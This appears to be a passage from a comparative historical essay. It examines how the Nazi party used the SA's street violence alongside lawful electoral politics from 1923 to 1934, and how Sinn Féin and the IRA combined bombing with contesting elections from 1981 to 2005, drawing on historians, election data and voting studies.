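The Bolsheviks won over the capital's garrison before they seized power. Adolf Hitler's National Socialist party attempted a coup in Munich on 8 and 9 November 1923 without any such support, and police gunfire ended it. Hitler had a recent model in Italy. In October 1922 Benito Mussolini's Fascist squads, which had spent two years attacking socialists, converged on Rome while Mussolini, who led a small party in parliament, bargained with politicians for office. King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign a decree of martial law and made Mussolini prime minister. The squads had probably helped at the polls too, since *Political Violence and Antisystem Voting* (Vigano, 2025) found that violence raised the Fascist vote between 1919 and 1921. Hitler copied the march but had no such bargain, because Gustav von Kahr, who governed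 Bavaria, refused to support him. A court convicted Hitler of high treason, though a sympathetic judge let him use the trial as a platform (Linder, *The 1924 Trial of Adolf Hitler*). The authorities banned the party. When Hitler rebuilt it in 1925, he committed it to winning office through elections but kept its uniformed fighters.

The new policy covered how the party would gain office, and its leaders made few promises about what they would do next. Wilhelm Frick, a Nazi deputy who became interior minister in 1933, told a meeting in October 1929 that the struggle would start with the ballot but that the party would carry out its programme by force. That same month Josef Terboven, a district leader, predicted that thirty Nazi deputies would start brawls in the Reichstag and discredit it, until there was enough disorder for the party to seize power. *Means Used by the Nazi Conspirators in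 Gaining Control*, from Nazi Conspiracy & Aggression, quotes both speeches. It was part of the American prosecution's case at Nuremberg, and the prosecutors chose the most damaging quotations they could find. But the speeches were public, so anyone who wanted to know the party's intentions could have learned them in 1929.

### What the storm troopers did for the party

The Nazi party's armed wing was the Sturmabteilung (SA), or Storm Division, founded in 1921. It grew from a few hundred men in Munich to more than 250,000 nationwide by 1932 (Haass, De Juan and colleagues, *Parliamentary representation and right-wing violence*, 2024). Its first job was to guard Nazi meetings. Other parties also had uniformed leagues, including the Social Democrats' Reichsbanner and the Communists' Red Front Fighters' League. The SA therefore looked less unusual than it would today and could often present its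 violence as self-defence.

The SA also staged marches. Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025), in *Going Viral*, used police records to trace the routes of Nazi marches through Hamburg in 1932 and compared votes in 622 precincts over six elections. The Nazi share rose by almost two percentage points more along the routes than in the least exposed precincts. Support then spread to neighbourhoods with social ties to those on the routes. The researchers inferred these ties from how influenza had spread through the city in 1918. In some places where the party was weak, however, the marches drove voters away. The study measures the effect of uniformed marches, so it can't show how beatings or killings affected the vote.

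The party also intimidated its opponents more directly. Joseph Goebbels, its leader in Berlin, organised squads there to break up opponents' meetings. During the 1930 election campaign, a large group of storm troopers, some armed with pistols and clubs, came to a Social Democratic meeting, threw out everyone who disagreed with them and turned it into a Nazi meeting.

The SA's size and reputation also made civil war seem possible if the party stayed out of office, though the number of deaths hardly supported this. Far Outliers' *Political Violence in Germany, 1932* (2024) quotes the historian Frank McDonough, who reports a newspaper's count of 457 people killed in political clashes between the start of 1923 and July 1931, in a country of about 65 million. McDonough considers the talk of near civil war greatly exaggerated. In the introduction to *Political Violence in the Weimar Republic, 1918–1933*,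 Dirk Schumann similarly argues that street fighting after 1921 was limited and in principle controllable, even in 1932. He thinks the damage to the republic came from the right's use of the violence to argue that democracy could not keep order.

Hitler built the SA to be seen. He wrote that the movement needed hundreds of thousands of fighters for its cause, and that it would clear its path by "the conquest of the streets", not by dagger, poison or pistol. A few hundred conspirators would have been easier to hide, but they could not have frightened a cabinet. Because the SA operated openly, opponents could not damage the party by revealing that it existed, but they could still expose proof that the party meant to use it against the state.

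### The oath at Leipzig

On 14 September 1930 the Nazi share of the vote rose to 18.3%, from under 3% two years earlier. Later that month three army lieutenants, Hans Ludin, Richard Scheringer and Friedrich Wendt, were on trial for treason at the supreme court in Leipzig because they had contacted Nazi leaders and called for Nazi cells in the army. The defence called Hitler as a witness on 25 September, which gave him a chance to reassure the army. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler on the Witness Stand at the Reich Court in Leipzig*, he testified that his party stayed within the law and respected the independence of the armed forces. He also said that heads would roll once the party was in power. The Nuremberg prosecutors' brief dates the testimony a year later.

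Germans came to call this statement the "oath of legality", according to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*. Hitler was promising to act lawfully before he took office and threatening what he would do afterwards, so the promise and the threat did not contradict each other. People responded to whichever part concerned them. Enderis (1930), in *Hitler Would Scrap Versailles Treaty and Use Guillotine*, told readers of the *New York Times* that a guillotine awaited the men who had made the German revolution of 1918. Shares in Berlin and Frankfurt fell by 6 to 29 points. According to the Taranaki Daily News' *Heads Will Roll Off* (1930), some investors feared that preparations for a revolution were further along than the authorities realised, but the police ridiculed the idea and called the speech propaganda.

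Time magazine reported that the court sentenced the lieutenants to eighteen months in a fortress but took no action against Hitler. He was a witness in the case, not a defendant, and it was far from clear that a politician broke the law by saying what his courts would do after he won an election.

The republic's legal defences were also weak. The 1922 law for the protection of the republic lapsed in July 1929 after the Reichstag failed to reach the two-thirds majority needed to renew it. Its March 1930 replacement left out every provision that needed such a majority. According to the introduction to *Staat und NSDAP 1930-1932* (Maurer and Wengst, 1977), a collection of official documents, neither the constitution nor most lawyers gave officials clear guidance on dealing with its enemies. Lawyers generally read freedom of expression broadly enough to cover party uniforms and military gear.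 The 1922 law had been more effective against secret societies, some of which responded by adopting lawful forms. A movement that recruited openly and swore to respect the constitution was much harder to prosecute.

### The Boxheim papers

In November 1931 a defector from the Nazi party gave the police in Frankfurt draft proclamations. Werner Best, a young judge who advised the party in the state of Hesse, had written them that summer, and local party leaders had discussed them at a farm called the Boxheimer Hof. The drafts described how the SA would govern after a Communist rising had swept away the existing authorities. It would take all public power, control the food supply, and punish resistance with death.

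The papers were much better evidence than a speech because they showed that party officials, one of them a judge, had worked out how to rule by force a year after Hitler had sworn to respect the constitution. Hitler denied knowing about them. The chief prosecutor at the supreme court accepted that the plan was aimed at Communists who, in its scenario, had already overthrown the government, so it would not be treason against that government. The court dropped the case in October 1932.

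Under the drafts, the SA would act only after someone else had broken the constitution. This condition protected the party much as Hitler's wording had protected him at Leipzig. A determined prosecutor could have pointed out that the Nazis constantly announced that a Communist rising was about to begin, so the party itself would have decided when the condition was met.

Chancellor Heinrich Brüning also had political reasons not to pursue the matter. His Catholic Centre Party was exploring a coalition with the Nazis in Hesse, and he wanted Hitler's cooperation in extending President Paul von Hindenburg's term without an election. The Boxheim papers did very little damage to the Nazis' chances of gaining power legally, because the ministers who could have used the papers against them wanted something from them. The papers did not put voters off either. In April 1932 Hitler lost the second round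 of the presidential election to Hindenburg but won almost 37% of the vote.

### The SA ban and the summer of 1932

By then the government had the legal means to act. Rüffler's *Vom Münchener Landfriedensbruch bis zum Mord von Potempa* lists a series of presidential emergency decrees, including one against political excesses on 28 March 1931. On 13 April 1932 Brüning's government used another to ban the SA throughout Germany. State governments had pressed for the ban because they were alarmed by signs that the SA had prepared for action on the day of the first presidential vote. The ban lasted two months and was the most serious step that any national government took against the party's armed track in these years.

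General Kurt von Schleicher, the army's chief political strategist, helped to undo it. He thought that a share in government would moderate the Nazis, as it had the Social Democrats, and that their voters would give a conservative government the popular support it lacked. Franz von Papen, who replaced Brüning on 1 June, later recalled Schleicher telling him about a deal with Hitler in which the government would lift the SA ban and dissolve the Reichstag, and the Nazis would tacitly support the new cabinet. Alpha History's *The appointment of Franz von Papen as chancellor* reprints the passage. Schleicher was long dead when Papen wrote it and could not dispute it, but the government did dissolve the Reichstag on 4 June and lift the ban in mid-June, as Papen's account of the deal would suggest.

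The SA's violence had led to the ban, which ministers could then offer to lift in exchange for the party's support. Any promise by the SA to behave meant little. In Prussia, the largest German state, clashes between the Nazis and their left-wing rivals killed at least 105 people in June and July, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Political Violence in 1933*. The Communists and Social Democrats fought partly to stop the Nazis' growth. The worst day was 17 July, when a large Nazi march went through Altona, a working-class Communist stronghold near Hamburg. Haass and colleagues report 12 dead and 54 injured.

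Three days later Papen removed Prussia's Social Democratic-led government, citing the disorder. The Prussian police had been the strongest force controlled by politicians loyal to the republic, and they now answered to Papen. These events fit Schumann's argument closely. The street fighting gave an authoritarian chancellor a pretext to take control of the Prussian police, even though it had not defeated them.

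Clashes killed eleven more people during the campaign's last weekend, according to the Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung's *A Bloody Conclusion to the Election Campaign* (1932). On 31 July the Nazis won 37.3% of the vote and became the largest party in the Reichstag.

### Potempa and the fall in November

Hitler expected the vote to make him chancellor. On 13 August Hindenburg, who disliked him, offered him only a place in someone else's government, and Hitler refused. An emergency decree of 9 August had introduced the death penalty for political killings. On 10 August SA men in the Silesian village of Potempa broke into the home of Konrad Pietrzuch, a Communist, and killed him. On 22 August a court sentenced five Nazis to death under the decree.

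Hitler telegraphed to the condemned men that he was bound to them "in unlimited faithfulness" and that their freedom was a question of honour. Hermann Göring, another Nazi leader, promised to fight for their release and sent their families 1,000 marks. Hitler had now publicly sided with convicted murderers, so nobody had to infer his link to the violence.

On 2 September Papen's government commuted the sentences to life imprisonment, reasoning that the killers could not have known about a decree only hours old. The argument had some legal merit, but Papen was also reluctant to execute five Nazis while he still hoped for their party's support. The five went free after Hitler took office.

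In the election of 6 November 1932 the Nazi share of the vote fell to 33.1%. Potempa may have driven away respectable voters, but other events since the July election may also have reduced the party's vote. Hitler had turned down a share in government, and in the last days of the campaign the Nazis joined the Communists in a Berlin transport strike, which probably displeased shopkeepers. Violence was also lighter in the autumn than in July. It is impossible to tell from the national result how much of the loss came from violence.

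### The bargain of January 1933

By late 1932 Papen and his conservative allies controlled the government and had President Hindenburg's confidence, but almost nobody in parliament supported them. About a third of voters supported Hitler, but he could not take office unless Hindenburg appointed him. Either side could have waited, and many observers thought waiting would favor the conservatives. If Hitler's party had been a tenth of its size, no amount of street fighting would have made him a candidate for chancellor.

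Papen planned to declare martial law and govern as a dictator, without the Reichstag. The threat of violence weakened this alternative. At a cabinet meeting on 2 December, an army officer, Eugen Ott, presented the results of a war game held the previous month. He reported that the army could not keep order if Nazis and Communists rose at the same time. Weimarer Republik's *December 1932* notes that the exercise also assumed a Polish attack in the east. Most of the ministers already opposed Papen's return, and the next day Hindenburg made Schleicher chancellor.

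*December 1932* calls the war game's scenario unrealistic and says that the army leadership under Schleicher, then defence minister, used the game to show that it had lost confidence in Papen. Otto Meissner, who ran the president's office, gave a compatible account in an affidavit at the end of 1945. Papen fell, he said, because he wanted to fight the Nazis and the army would not support him, while Schleicher believed he could govern with the Nazis' support (Meissner, 1945). Meissner had taken part in the disaster he was describing and had reason to put the blame elsewhere. But neither account suggests that the generals were simply terrified of the SA, and they found an exaggerated threat useful in removing a chancellor they no longer wanted.

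Schleicher failed to win Nazi support. He had placed his hopes in Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation and favoured joining a government, but Strasser resigned his offices in early December. In late January Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone new elections beyond the constitutional limit, and Hindenburg refused. Schleicher was now proposing much the same emergency rule that his own ministry had called too dangerous eight weeks earlier, and the war game meant for Papen must have made his request harder to defend.

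Papen, who wanted revenge on Schleicher, had met Hitler secretly on 4 January. They agreed on a coalition with Hitler as chancellor and Papen as his deputy, and persuaded Hindenburg to accept it. The new cabinet took office on 30 January with only two other Nazis, Frick and Göring. The conservatives believed that they could control Hitler because they outnumbered the Nazis in the cabinet. But they ignored the SA and Göring's new post in the Prussian interior ministry, which put him in charge of the police that Papen had taken from the Social Democrats the previous July.

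### Force with the law behind it

In mid-February Göring ordered the Prussian police to help the SA and the SS, a smaller Nazi paramilitary force. He then enrolled men from both as auxiliary police. Breaking up a left-wing meeting had been an offence in January, but in late February, in the middle of an election campaign, storm troopers could do it as officers of the state.

On the night of 27 February someone set fire to the Reichstag. Hindenburg signed an emergency decree the next day that suspended basic civil liberties, including protection from arbitrary arrest. The police and the SA arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats. In March and April the regime put an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 opponents in "protective custody" in concentration camps, where guards routinely beat and tortured them.

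Even under these conditions the Nazis won only 43.9% on 5 March and needed their conservative partners for a majority. Hitler wanted an Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament but needed two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. The Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding. Storm troopers crowded the opera house where the Reichstag met on 23 March. The Centre Party's votes were decisive, and its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, persuaded most of his colleagues to vote in favour. He acted partly out of fear of Nazi violence and partly because he believed patriotic forces should unite, according to Martin Menke's research, which Beck and Jones summarise in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats opposed.

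Each measure made the next one easier. The police order freed the SA to attack opponents during the campaign, and the fire decree removed those opponents' legal protection. With the Communist deputies absent and the Centre Party frightened, the cabinet could obtain by vote a power it would otherwise have had to take unconstitutionally. Civil servants and judges who might have resisted a putsch could tell themselves that they were obeying the law. On 21 March the government issued an amnesty for offences committed in the "national revolution" and in the struggle leading up to it.

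By the end of May the Nazis had forced out some 500 municipal administrators and 70 mayors. In Bavaria, the governing Catholic party meant to resist. Its representatives tried to negotiate a peaceful transfer of power, but Berlin stalled them while the violence continued. Storm troopers also occupied the offices of companies and business associations, apparently without Hitler's approval. When he stopped them, business leaders took it as a sign that he respected private enterprise. He won their gratitude by calling off his own men, which he could do because he led both the party's legal politics and its violence, and business leaders had nobody else to ask. On 14 July a new law made the Nazi party the only legal party.

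### The strain between party and SA

The two tracks had been difficult to hold together from the beginning. The SA was formally separate from the party, and its members were mostly working-class men, many of them unemployed, while party members were mostly middle-class. Local party officials collected the money and passed little of it on, so storm troopers often paid for their own uniforms and travel. They resented risking injury so that other men could sit in parliament.

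In August 1930 some SA leaders demanded high places on the party's list of Reichstag candidates. Hitler refused and declared that no one could hold both an SA command and a seat in parliament. Men under Walther Stennes, who commanded the SA in Berlin and the east, wrecked the party's Berlin office two weeks before the September election. Hitler came to the city, promised the SA more money and took over its supreme command.

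The second revolt was about legality. After the emergency decree of March 1931, Hitler ordered the SA to obey it strictly, to avoid giving the government grounds for a ban. Stennes objected, Hitler dismissed him, and on 1 April his followers occupied the party's offices and newspaper in Berlin. They held out for only a few days because Stennes had no money and most of the SA stayed loyal to Hitler. The party's leaders controlled their armed supporters better than the Bolsheviks had in July 1917, but that control depended heavily on the SA's loyalty to Hitler and its expectation that he would soon reward it.

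Electoral success could lead to more violence. Haass and colleagues studied the weeks after the July 1932 election, when the Nazis had won seats but no share in government. A party gained one seat for every 60,000 votes in a district and filled its seats from the top of its list, so whether a candidate near the cutoff got in was close to chance. They compared the home towns of Nazi candidates who had narrowly won a seat with those of candidates who had narrowly missed one. About a fifth of all the towns had at least one clash between the SA and the Communists in August and early September. Having a deputy raised the likelihood of a clash by between 27 and 78 percentage points, depending on the method, though the highest estimates rest on only 69 towns. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference before the election.

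Reports from SA commanders help to explain this finding, which is still in draft. Units in areas with many elected Nazis recruited more men but were also more pessimistic about the party's political future. The lawful campaign therefore brought the SA more fighters while giving them less reason to believe in lawful methods. According to research by Bruce Campbell that Beck and Jones summarise, years of constant campaigning had left many storm troopers exhausted and resentful, and the many new recruits hid how many men were leaving. Hitler probably could not have kept the SA waiting indefinitely.

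The conflict continued after Hitler took office. In July 1933 he announced that the revolution was over, but Ernst Röhm, the SA's chief of staff, and other commanders called for a "second revolution" and hoped that the SA would replace the professional army. By 1934 the SA had between three and four million men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000. Army leaders demanded that Hitler deal with the SA. *Hotel Hanslbauer in Bad Wiessee*, from German History in Documents and Images, recounts that Hindenburg threatened on 21 June to impose martial law.

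Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 the SS murdered Röhm and most of the SA's leadership. It also killed Schleicher, Strasser, Kahr and two of Papen's aides. Scholars have identified 90 victims by name, and the total was probably about 100, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Röhm Purge*. Röhm had not been planning a coup, and Hitler knew it. On 3 July the cabinet passed a law declaring the murders legal. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, the army supported Hitler's takeover of the presidency and swore an oath to him personally.

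The SA was valuable to Hitler because it put pressure on people who could grant or refuse him office. It was most useful in the months just after he took office in January 1933, and he turned on it only when he had no opponents left for it to intimidate. By then it mostly frightened the generals, whose cooperation he needed for rearmament. So the SA was not chiefly a hedge against the failure of lawful politics, since a hedge would have lost much of its purpose once he took office.

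### How much did the violence achieve?

Violence seems to have helped the party win votes. In *Political Violence and Anti-System Voting in Interwar Germany*, Bormann and Vigano compared municipalities over the nine national elections from 1919 to 1933. Extreme nationalist parties gained support in places with political violence, whether the far right or the far left committed it, and the Communists lost support. They argue that nationalists could pose as defenders of the nation against a threat. If they are right, a brawl could win the Nazis votes even if the SA had started it. Witten/Herdecke University's *How political violence strengthened Hitler and Mussolini*, a summary of the larger project, reports similar patterns in Austria and Czechoslovakia.

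These comparisons follow the same places over time, which removes many lasting differences between places such as a port and a farming village. But the SA may have picked fights where the party was about to grow anyway. The finding also concerns gains in some places relative to others, so it does not conflict with a fall in the party's national vote like that of November 1932. It suggests that the violence helped only one side, because the Communists fought in the same streets and lost votes as a result.

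Historians disagree more about how the party got from votes to office. Karl Dietrich Bracher blamed the small group around Hindenburg, including Papen and Schleicher, whose choices mattered because parliament was paralysed. Henry Turner went further, arguing that the party was close to collapse until Papen met Hitler on 4 January 1933, and that Schleicher could still have kept Hitler out afterwards if he had acted. Heinrich August Winkler also stresses that the conservatives had other options. Hans Mommsen spread the responsibility more widely, but also criticised the conservative elites for believing they could control Hitler. All four historians agree that the SA did not force anyone to appoint Hitler.

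They are persuasive about 30 January. The party had just lost votes and one of its most important leaders, and the army was still far better armed than the SA. But intrigue alone does not explain why the men around Hindenburg thought emergency rule so dangerous, or why Papen had been able to take over Prussia in July. In both cases violence had provided an argument, as Schumann says, and politicians used it for their own aims. After 30 January violence explains much more. History Today's *Political Violence and the Nazi Seizure of Power* points out that violence consolidated Nazi power over the rest of 1933, although many observers and many Nazis that year stressed how peaceful the takeover was.

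The authorities could probably have reduced both the violence and the party's vote. In *Cursed Inheritance*, Bondeli studied the republic's replacement of local law enforcement officials inherited from the monarchy, some of whom had ignored or even helped anti-democratic groups. On average, a replacement cut the Nazi share of the vote by two percentage points and raised that of the pro-democratic parties by more than three, and lethal political violence became less common. But these effects took years, and a government that began replacing the officials only after the Nazi breakthrough of September 1930 would have had less than two years before Papen took control of Prussia.

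## The cost of violence in votes: Irish republicans, 1981–2005

Storm-trooper violence seems to have helped the Nazi party at the polls, whereas the bombing campaign of the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) probably held down Sinn Féin's vote. Republican leaders still pursued both bombing and elections for most of the sixteen years from 1981. They had a precedent in an earlier Sinn Féin, which won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats in the UK general election of December 1918 on a promise of an independent republic. Its members refused to sit in London and instead set up a parliament in Dublin, and from 1919 the original Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought a guerrilla war against British forces. In 1921 the British government agreed to negotiate, and 26 of Ireland's 32 counties soon became self-governing. The other six stayed in the United Kingdom as Northern Ireland, where Protestant unionists,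 who wanted to remain British, outnumbered Catholic nationalists, most of whom wanted a united Ireland. Republicans, the nationalists most willing to use force, concluded that force had worked once and could work again.

### From the hunger strike to the ballot box

The PIRA, which most people called the IRA, split from an older organisation in 1969 as violence grew in Northern Ireland. Its leaders expected force to make the British government negotiate, and it did in 1972 and 1975, but the talks achieved little both times. Once the IRA stopped shooting, the government had less reason to listen to it. The unionist parties, the Irish government and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the non-violent party that most nationalists supported, could all cite their support among voters. Republicans could not, partly because the British government had outlawed Sinn Féin in Northern Ireland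 until May 1974 and partly because they regarded elections there as illegitimate.

Leahy (2025), in *Tactical use of armed struggle*, argues that the leaders who took over after 1975 learned from this. They decided to keep the IRA's campaign going at a level it could sustain, and to build a political following so that the government could not ignore them after the next ceasefire. At first they doubted that elections were the way to build that following and tried to create an underground state instead, but it failed to attract most nationalists, who backed the SDLP.

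A prison protest changed their minds. From 1976 the British government treated newly convicted paramilitaries as ordinary criminals, and IRA prisoners demanded political status. They went on hunger strike in 1980 and again in 1981, when Bobby Sands led them. That April, while on hunger strike, Sands stood for the UK parliament in a by-election in Fermanagh and South Tyrone. The SDLP did not run, and he narrowly beat his only opponent, a unionist. He died on 5 May, and nine more prisoners died before the strike ended. Parliament changed the law to stop prisoners from standing, so Sands's election agent ran in his place that August and won. Voters in the Republic of Ireland had meanwhile elected two prisoners to the parliament in Dublin.

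Those votes did not necessarily show support for bombing. Many voters wanted to save a man's life or protest against the government's handling of the prisons, and nationalists in Fermanagh had no other candidate. But the votes showed republican leaders that large numbers of people would vote for an IRA member under some circumstances.

At Sinn Féin's annual conference that autumn, Danny Morrison, the party's director of publicity, argued for contesting elections. He asked whether anyone really believed they could win the war through the ballot box, and then whether anyone would object if they took power "with a ballot paper in this hand and an Armalite in this hand". The Armalite was a rifle the IRA used, and the policy became known as "the Armalite and ballot box". According to The Economist's *United, across the border*, many in the IRA feared that contesting elections would legitimise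 the status quo.

The IRA was to apply pressure while Sinn Féin won a mandate that would last after the shooting stopped. Weekly Worker's *Going respectable* explains that the party also wanted votes to prove its struggle was political, because a government would find it hard to call people criminals when tens of thousands had voted for them. In 1986 Gerry Adams, by then Sinn Féin's president, called armed struggle a tactic and accepted that bombing could not bring about an independent Ireland, but he also thought that without the IRA nobody would be discussing Ireland at all. He and Morrison both saw the two tracks as complements, each supposed to make the other more effective.

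### Sinn Féin's electoral record

The vote shares below come from Melaugh's *Political party support in Northern Ireland, 1969 to 2015*, and the seat counts from ARK's *Election results in Northern Ireland since 1973*. The table omits the 1986 by-elections, which covered only fifteen constituencies.

| Election in Northern Ireland | Sinn Féin vote | SDLP vote | Sinn Féin seats | IRA campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
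| 1982 Assembly | 10.1% | 18.8% | 5 | active |
| 1983 UK parliament | 13.4% | 17.9% | 1 | active |
| 1984 European | 13.3% | 22.1% | 0 | active |
| 1985 councils | 11.8% | 17.8% | 59 | active |
| 1987 UK parliament | 11.4% | 21.1% | 1 | active |
| 1989 councils | 11.3% | 21.2% | 43 | active |
| 1989 European | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0 | active |
| 1992 UK parliament | 10.0% | 23.5% | 0 | active |
| 1993 councils | 12.5% | 21.9% | 51 | active |
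| 1994 European | 9.9% | 28.9% | 0 | active |
| 1996 Forum | 15.5% | 21.4% | 17 | resumed |
| 1997 UK parliament | 16.1% | 24.1% | 2 | resumed |
| 1997 councils | 16.9% | 20.7% | 74 | resumed |
| 1998 Assembly | 17.7% | 21.9% | 18 | ceasefire |
| 1999 European | 17.4% | 28.1% | 0 | ceasefire |
| 2001 UK parliament | 21.7% | 21.0% | 4 | ceasefire |
| 2001 councils | 20.7% | 19.4% | 108 | ceasefire |
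| 2003 Assembly | 23.5% | 17.0% | 24 | ceasefire |
| 2004 European | 26.3% | 15.9% | 1 | ceasefire |
| 2005 UK parliament | 24.3% | 17.5% | 5 | ceasefire |
| 2005 councils | 23.3% | 17.4% | 126 | ceasefire |

Sinn Féin won 64,191 votes in the October 1982 Assembly election (McKenna, *Assembly Election (NI) Wednesday 20 October 1982*). The next year Adams won West Belfast, and the party came within five percentage points of the SDLP. Republicans seemed as though they might soon represent most nationalists, but then their vote stopped growing. In 1985 the British and Irish governments signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement, which gave Dublin a consultative role in Northern Ireland. They hoped, among other things, to show nationalists that the SDLP's methods worked.

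On 8 November 1987 an IRA bomb killed eleven people at a Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Enniskillen, County Fermanagh. The IRA said it had been aiming at the security forces and expressed regret, but the bombing caused immediate and widespread outrage, including among nationalists. In the council elections of May 1989, Sinn Féin lost 16 of its 59 seats, including four of its eight in Fermanagh.

The Enniskillen bombing may not explain all of Sinn Féin's losses, since the party's share of the vote had fallen by only half a point since 1985, while the SDLP's had risen by more than three points. Under Northern Ireland's system of ranked voting, a small party also needs lower preferences from other parties' supporters to win the last seats in a district, and Sinn Féin may have received fewer of these. The bombing probably hurt the party most among voters who would never have ranked it first.

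In 1992 Adams lost West Belfast to the SDLP, whose candidate received tactical votes from unionists. The IRA declared a ceasefire on 31 August 1994, ended it on 9 February 1996 with a bomb in London's Docklands, and declared another in July 1997. Sinn Féin then joined the talks that produced the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998. The party narrowly overtook the SDLP in 2001 and was well ahead by 2003.

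Mitchell, in *Party Competition and Voting Behaviour Since the Agreement*, calculates that Sinn Féin averaged about 11% of the vote in the ten elections from 1982 to 1994 and 20% afterwards. He calls the 1994 ceasefire the catalyst, but the party's newspaper, An Phoblacht (2005), pointed out that the vote had begun to recover before then. The council results support this, since the party's share rose from 11.3% in 1989 to 12.5% in 1993, though that gain was small compared with the later rise.

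The three elections of 1996 and 1997 are harder to reconcile with a simple account in which bombings lost Sinn Féin votes. They took place after the Docklands bomb and before the second ceasefire, but the party beat its results of the early 1990s by several points. Republican News (1997) reported that the party's vote in South Down had risen from 1,843 in 1992 to 5,127. Many nationalists blamed the British government for the breakdown of the first ceasefire, and some may have voted for Sinn Féin to encourage another. Voters seem to have responded to what they expected the movement to do next as well as to what the IRA was doing at the time.

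### Who voted for Sinn Féin

*The Armalite and the ballot box* (2004), by the political scientist Ian McAllister, used survey data collected over four decades to examine where Sinn Féin's support came from. The party drew mainly on new voters and people who had not voted before, at a time when Catholics made up a growing share of young voters. It therefore increased the total nationalist vote without reducing the SDLP's. Adams's personal influence and public support for the IRA's campaign both helped the party mobilise these people. McAllister concludes that running the military and electoral campaigns in parallel brought major political gains.

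ARK notes that independent nationalists and republicans had won a significant share of the vote before 1982 and that Sinn Féin then absorbed almost all of it, which explains some of the party's early growth. Between the UK elections of 1979 and 1983, the smaller nationalist groups fell from 8.2% to nothing and the SDLP lost two points, while the total nationalist share rose by just over three. Those changes account for all of Sinn Féin's 13.4%. But when turnout changes, a lot of movement among voters may not show up in vote shares, so surveys of individuals are better evidence of who switched.

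After 1998 Sinn Féin grew in a different way, by drawing voters from the SDLP. In a survey conducted around the 2003 Assembly election, almost a fifth of people who had voted SDLP in 1998 said they had moved to Sinn Féin. Mitchell reports that these switchers made up 28% of Sinn Féin's 2003 vote, and that 94% of the party's 1998 voters had stayed with it. People do not always remember accurately how they voted five years earlier, but the SDLP's falling vote totals are consistent with the survey.

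Together, the surveys suggest that the armed campaign both attracted and repelled voters. It helped Sinn Féin with a minority of nationalists, many of them young or previously uninterested in elections, who admired the IRA or at least did not object to it. It also limited the party's support, because SDLP voters would not switch in large numbers while the killing continued. Within that limit, Sinn Féin could hold a tenth of the vote but not become the leading nationalist party.

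The series cannot isolate the effect of violence, because several other changes came with the 1994 ceasefire or close to it. The British government lifted its broadcasting restrictions on Sinn Féin the following month, and Adams had recently made his first visit to the United States. Later the party gained ministers and a share of the credit for the agreement, and in 2001 John Hume, the SDLP's best-known leader, retired. All of this would have helped Sinn Féin, and none of it would have been likely if the IRA had kept bombing. The end of the campaign was probably necessary for most of the party's growth, but the figures cannot show how much of that growth came directly from voters' relief that the violence had stopped.

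### How each track limited the other

Contesting elections gave republicans regular, public measurements of what nationalists would tolerate. Before 1982 the IRA could assume that its community silently approved. From then on, Sinn Féin councillors had to knock on doors in the weeks after a bombing, and election results arrived every year or two. At the party's annual conference in 1989, Adams urged the IRA to be more careful to avoid killing civilians. The IRA could not easily comply, because a bombing campaign in towns produces mistakes however careful the bombers try to be.

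Electoral politics and the armed campaign also competed for money and people. Ivor Bell, a former IRA chief of staff, objected in the mid-1980s that elections were draining resources from the war, and the IRA expelled him. Some members did both political and armed work, which put the politicians in danger. Loyalist paramilitaries, the republicans' unionist counterparts, killed several Sinn Féin councillors around 1990.

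In the Republic of Ireland, the armed campaign did almost nothing for Sinn Féin. There were no British soldiers on the streets there, and most people regarded the IRA as a threat to their own state. Allen (2014) describes Sinn Féin as close to a pariah party in the early 1990s, with police officers regularly visiting its members. It won under 2% of the vote in the Irish general election of 1992. This was a serious problem for a movement that claimed to act for the whole island, and republican leaders had said as early as 1977 that they needed support in the south.

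Sinn Féin's most valuable potential allies were the SDLP and the Irish government. Both wanted the violence to end, and both began talking to republicans in the late 1980s. Leahy thinks they did so because of the IRA's persistence combined with Sinn Féin's share of the nationalist vote, which he puts at about 35% by the 1990s. A settlement without republicans looked unlikely to hold. They could press London to let Sinn Féin into formal talks, but they could hardly do so while the IRA was bombing.

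### Tolerated but restricted

The British government could have outlawed Sinn Féin again at any time. It had legalised the party in 1974 to draw republicans into politics, and kept it legal even after Morrison announced that republicans would use both the rifle and the ballot paper. A ban would have removed any incentive for republicans to prefer votes to violence, and given an elected party a grievance to take to voters.

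The government made the party's work harder instead. From October 1988 to September 1994 it barred British broadcasters from carrying the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin, the IRA and several other organisations. Broadcasters got round this by having actors read the words, and the restriction did not apply during election campaigns. The Irish state broadcaster, RTÉ, had kept Sinn Féin off the air for much longer. From 1989 candidates for Northern Ireland's councils also had to sign a declaration that they would not support terrorism, and Sinn Féin's candidates did so.

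Nobody can say how a full ban would have affected Sinn Féin's vote, but keeping the party legal and restricted gave republicans a choice they would not have had under a ban. They could continue the IRA's campaign and accept a restricted party with limited support, or end the campaign and gain access to television, ministers and negotiations. The British government could make each option more or less attractive.

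### Ceasefires and splits

Each move towards politics risked dividing the movement. Since the 1920s, whenever a republican faction had chosen a political settlement, a sizeable minority had broken away to keep fighting. In 1986 the IRA and Sinn Féin ended their ban on taking seats in the Dublin parliament. Ruairí Ó Brádaigh and Dáithí Ó Conaill, who had led the movement in the early 1970s, walked out with a minority of supporters and formed a rival party. The Continuity IRA grew out of the same split.

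The leadership had prepared carefully and kept most of its members, but the episode showed that it would have to move slowly. It had proposed only a limited change, taking seats in a parliament that most Irish people had accepted for sixty years, and had still lost two of its best-known figures. Persuading members to accept British rule in Northern Ireland, even temporarily, would be much harder.

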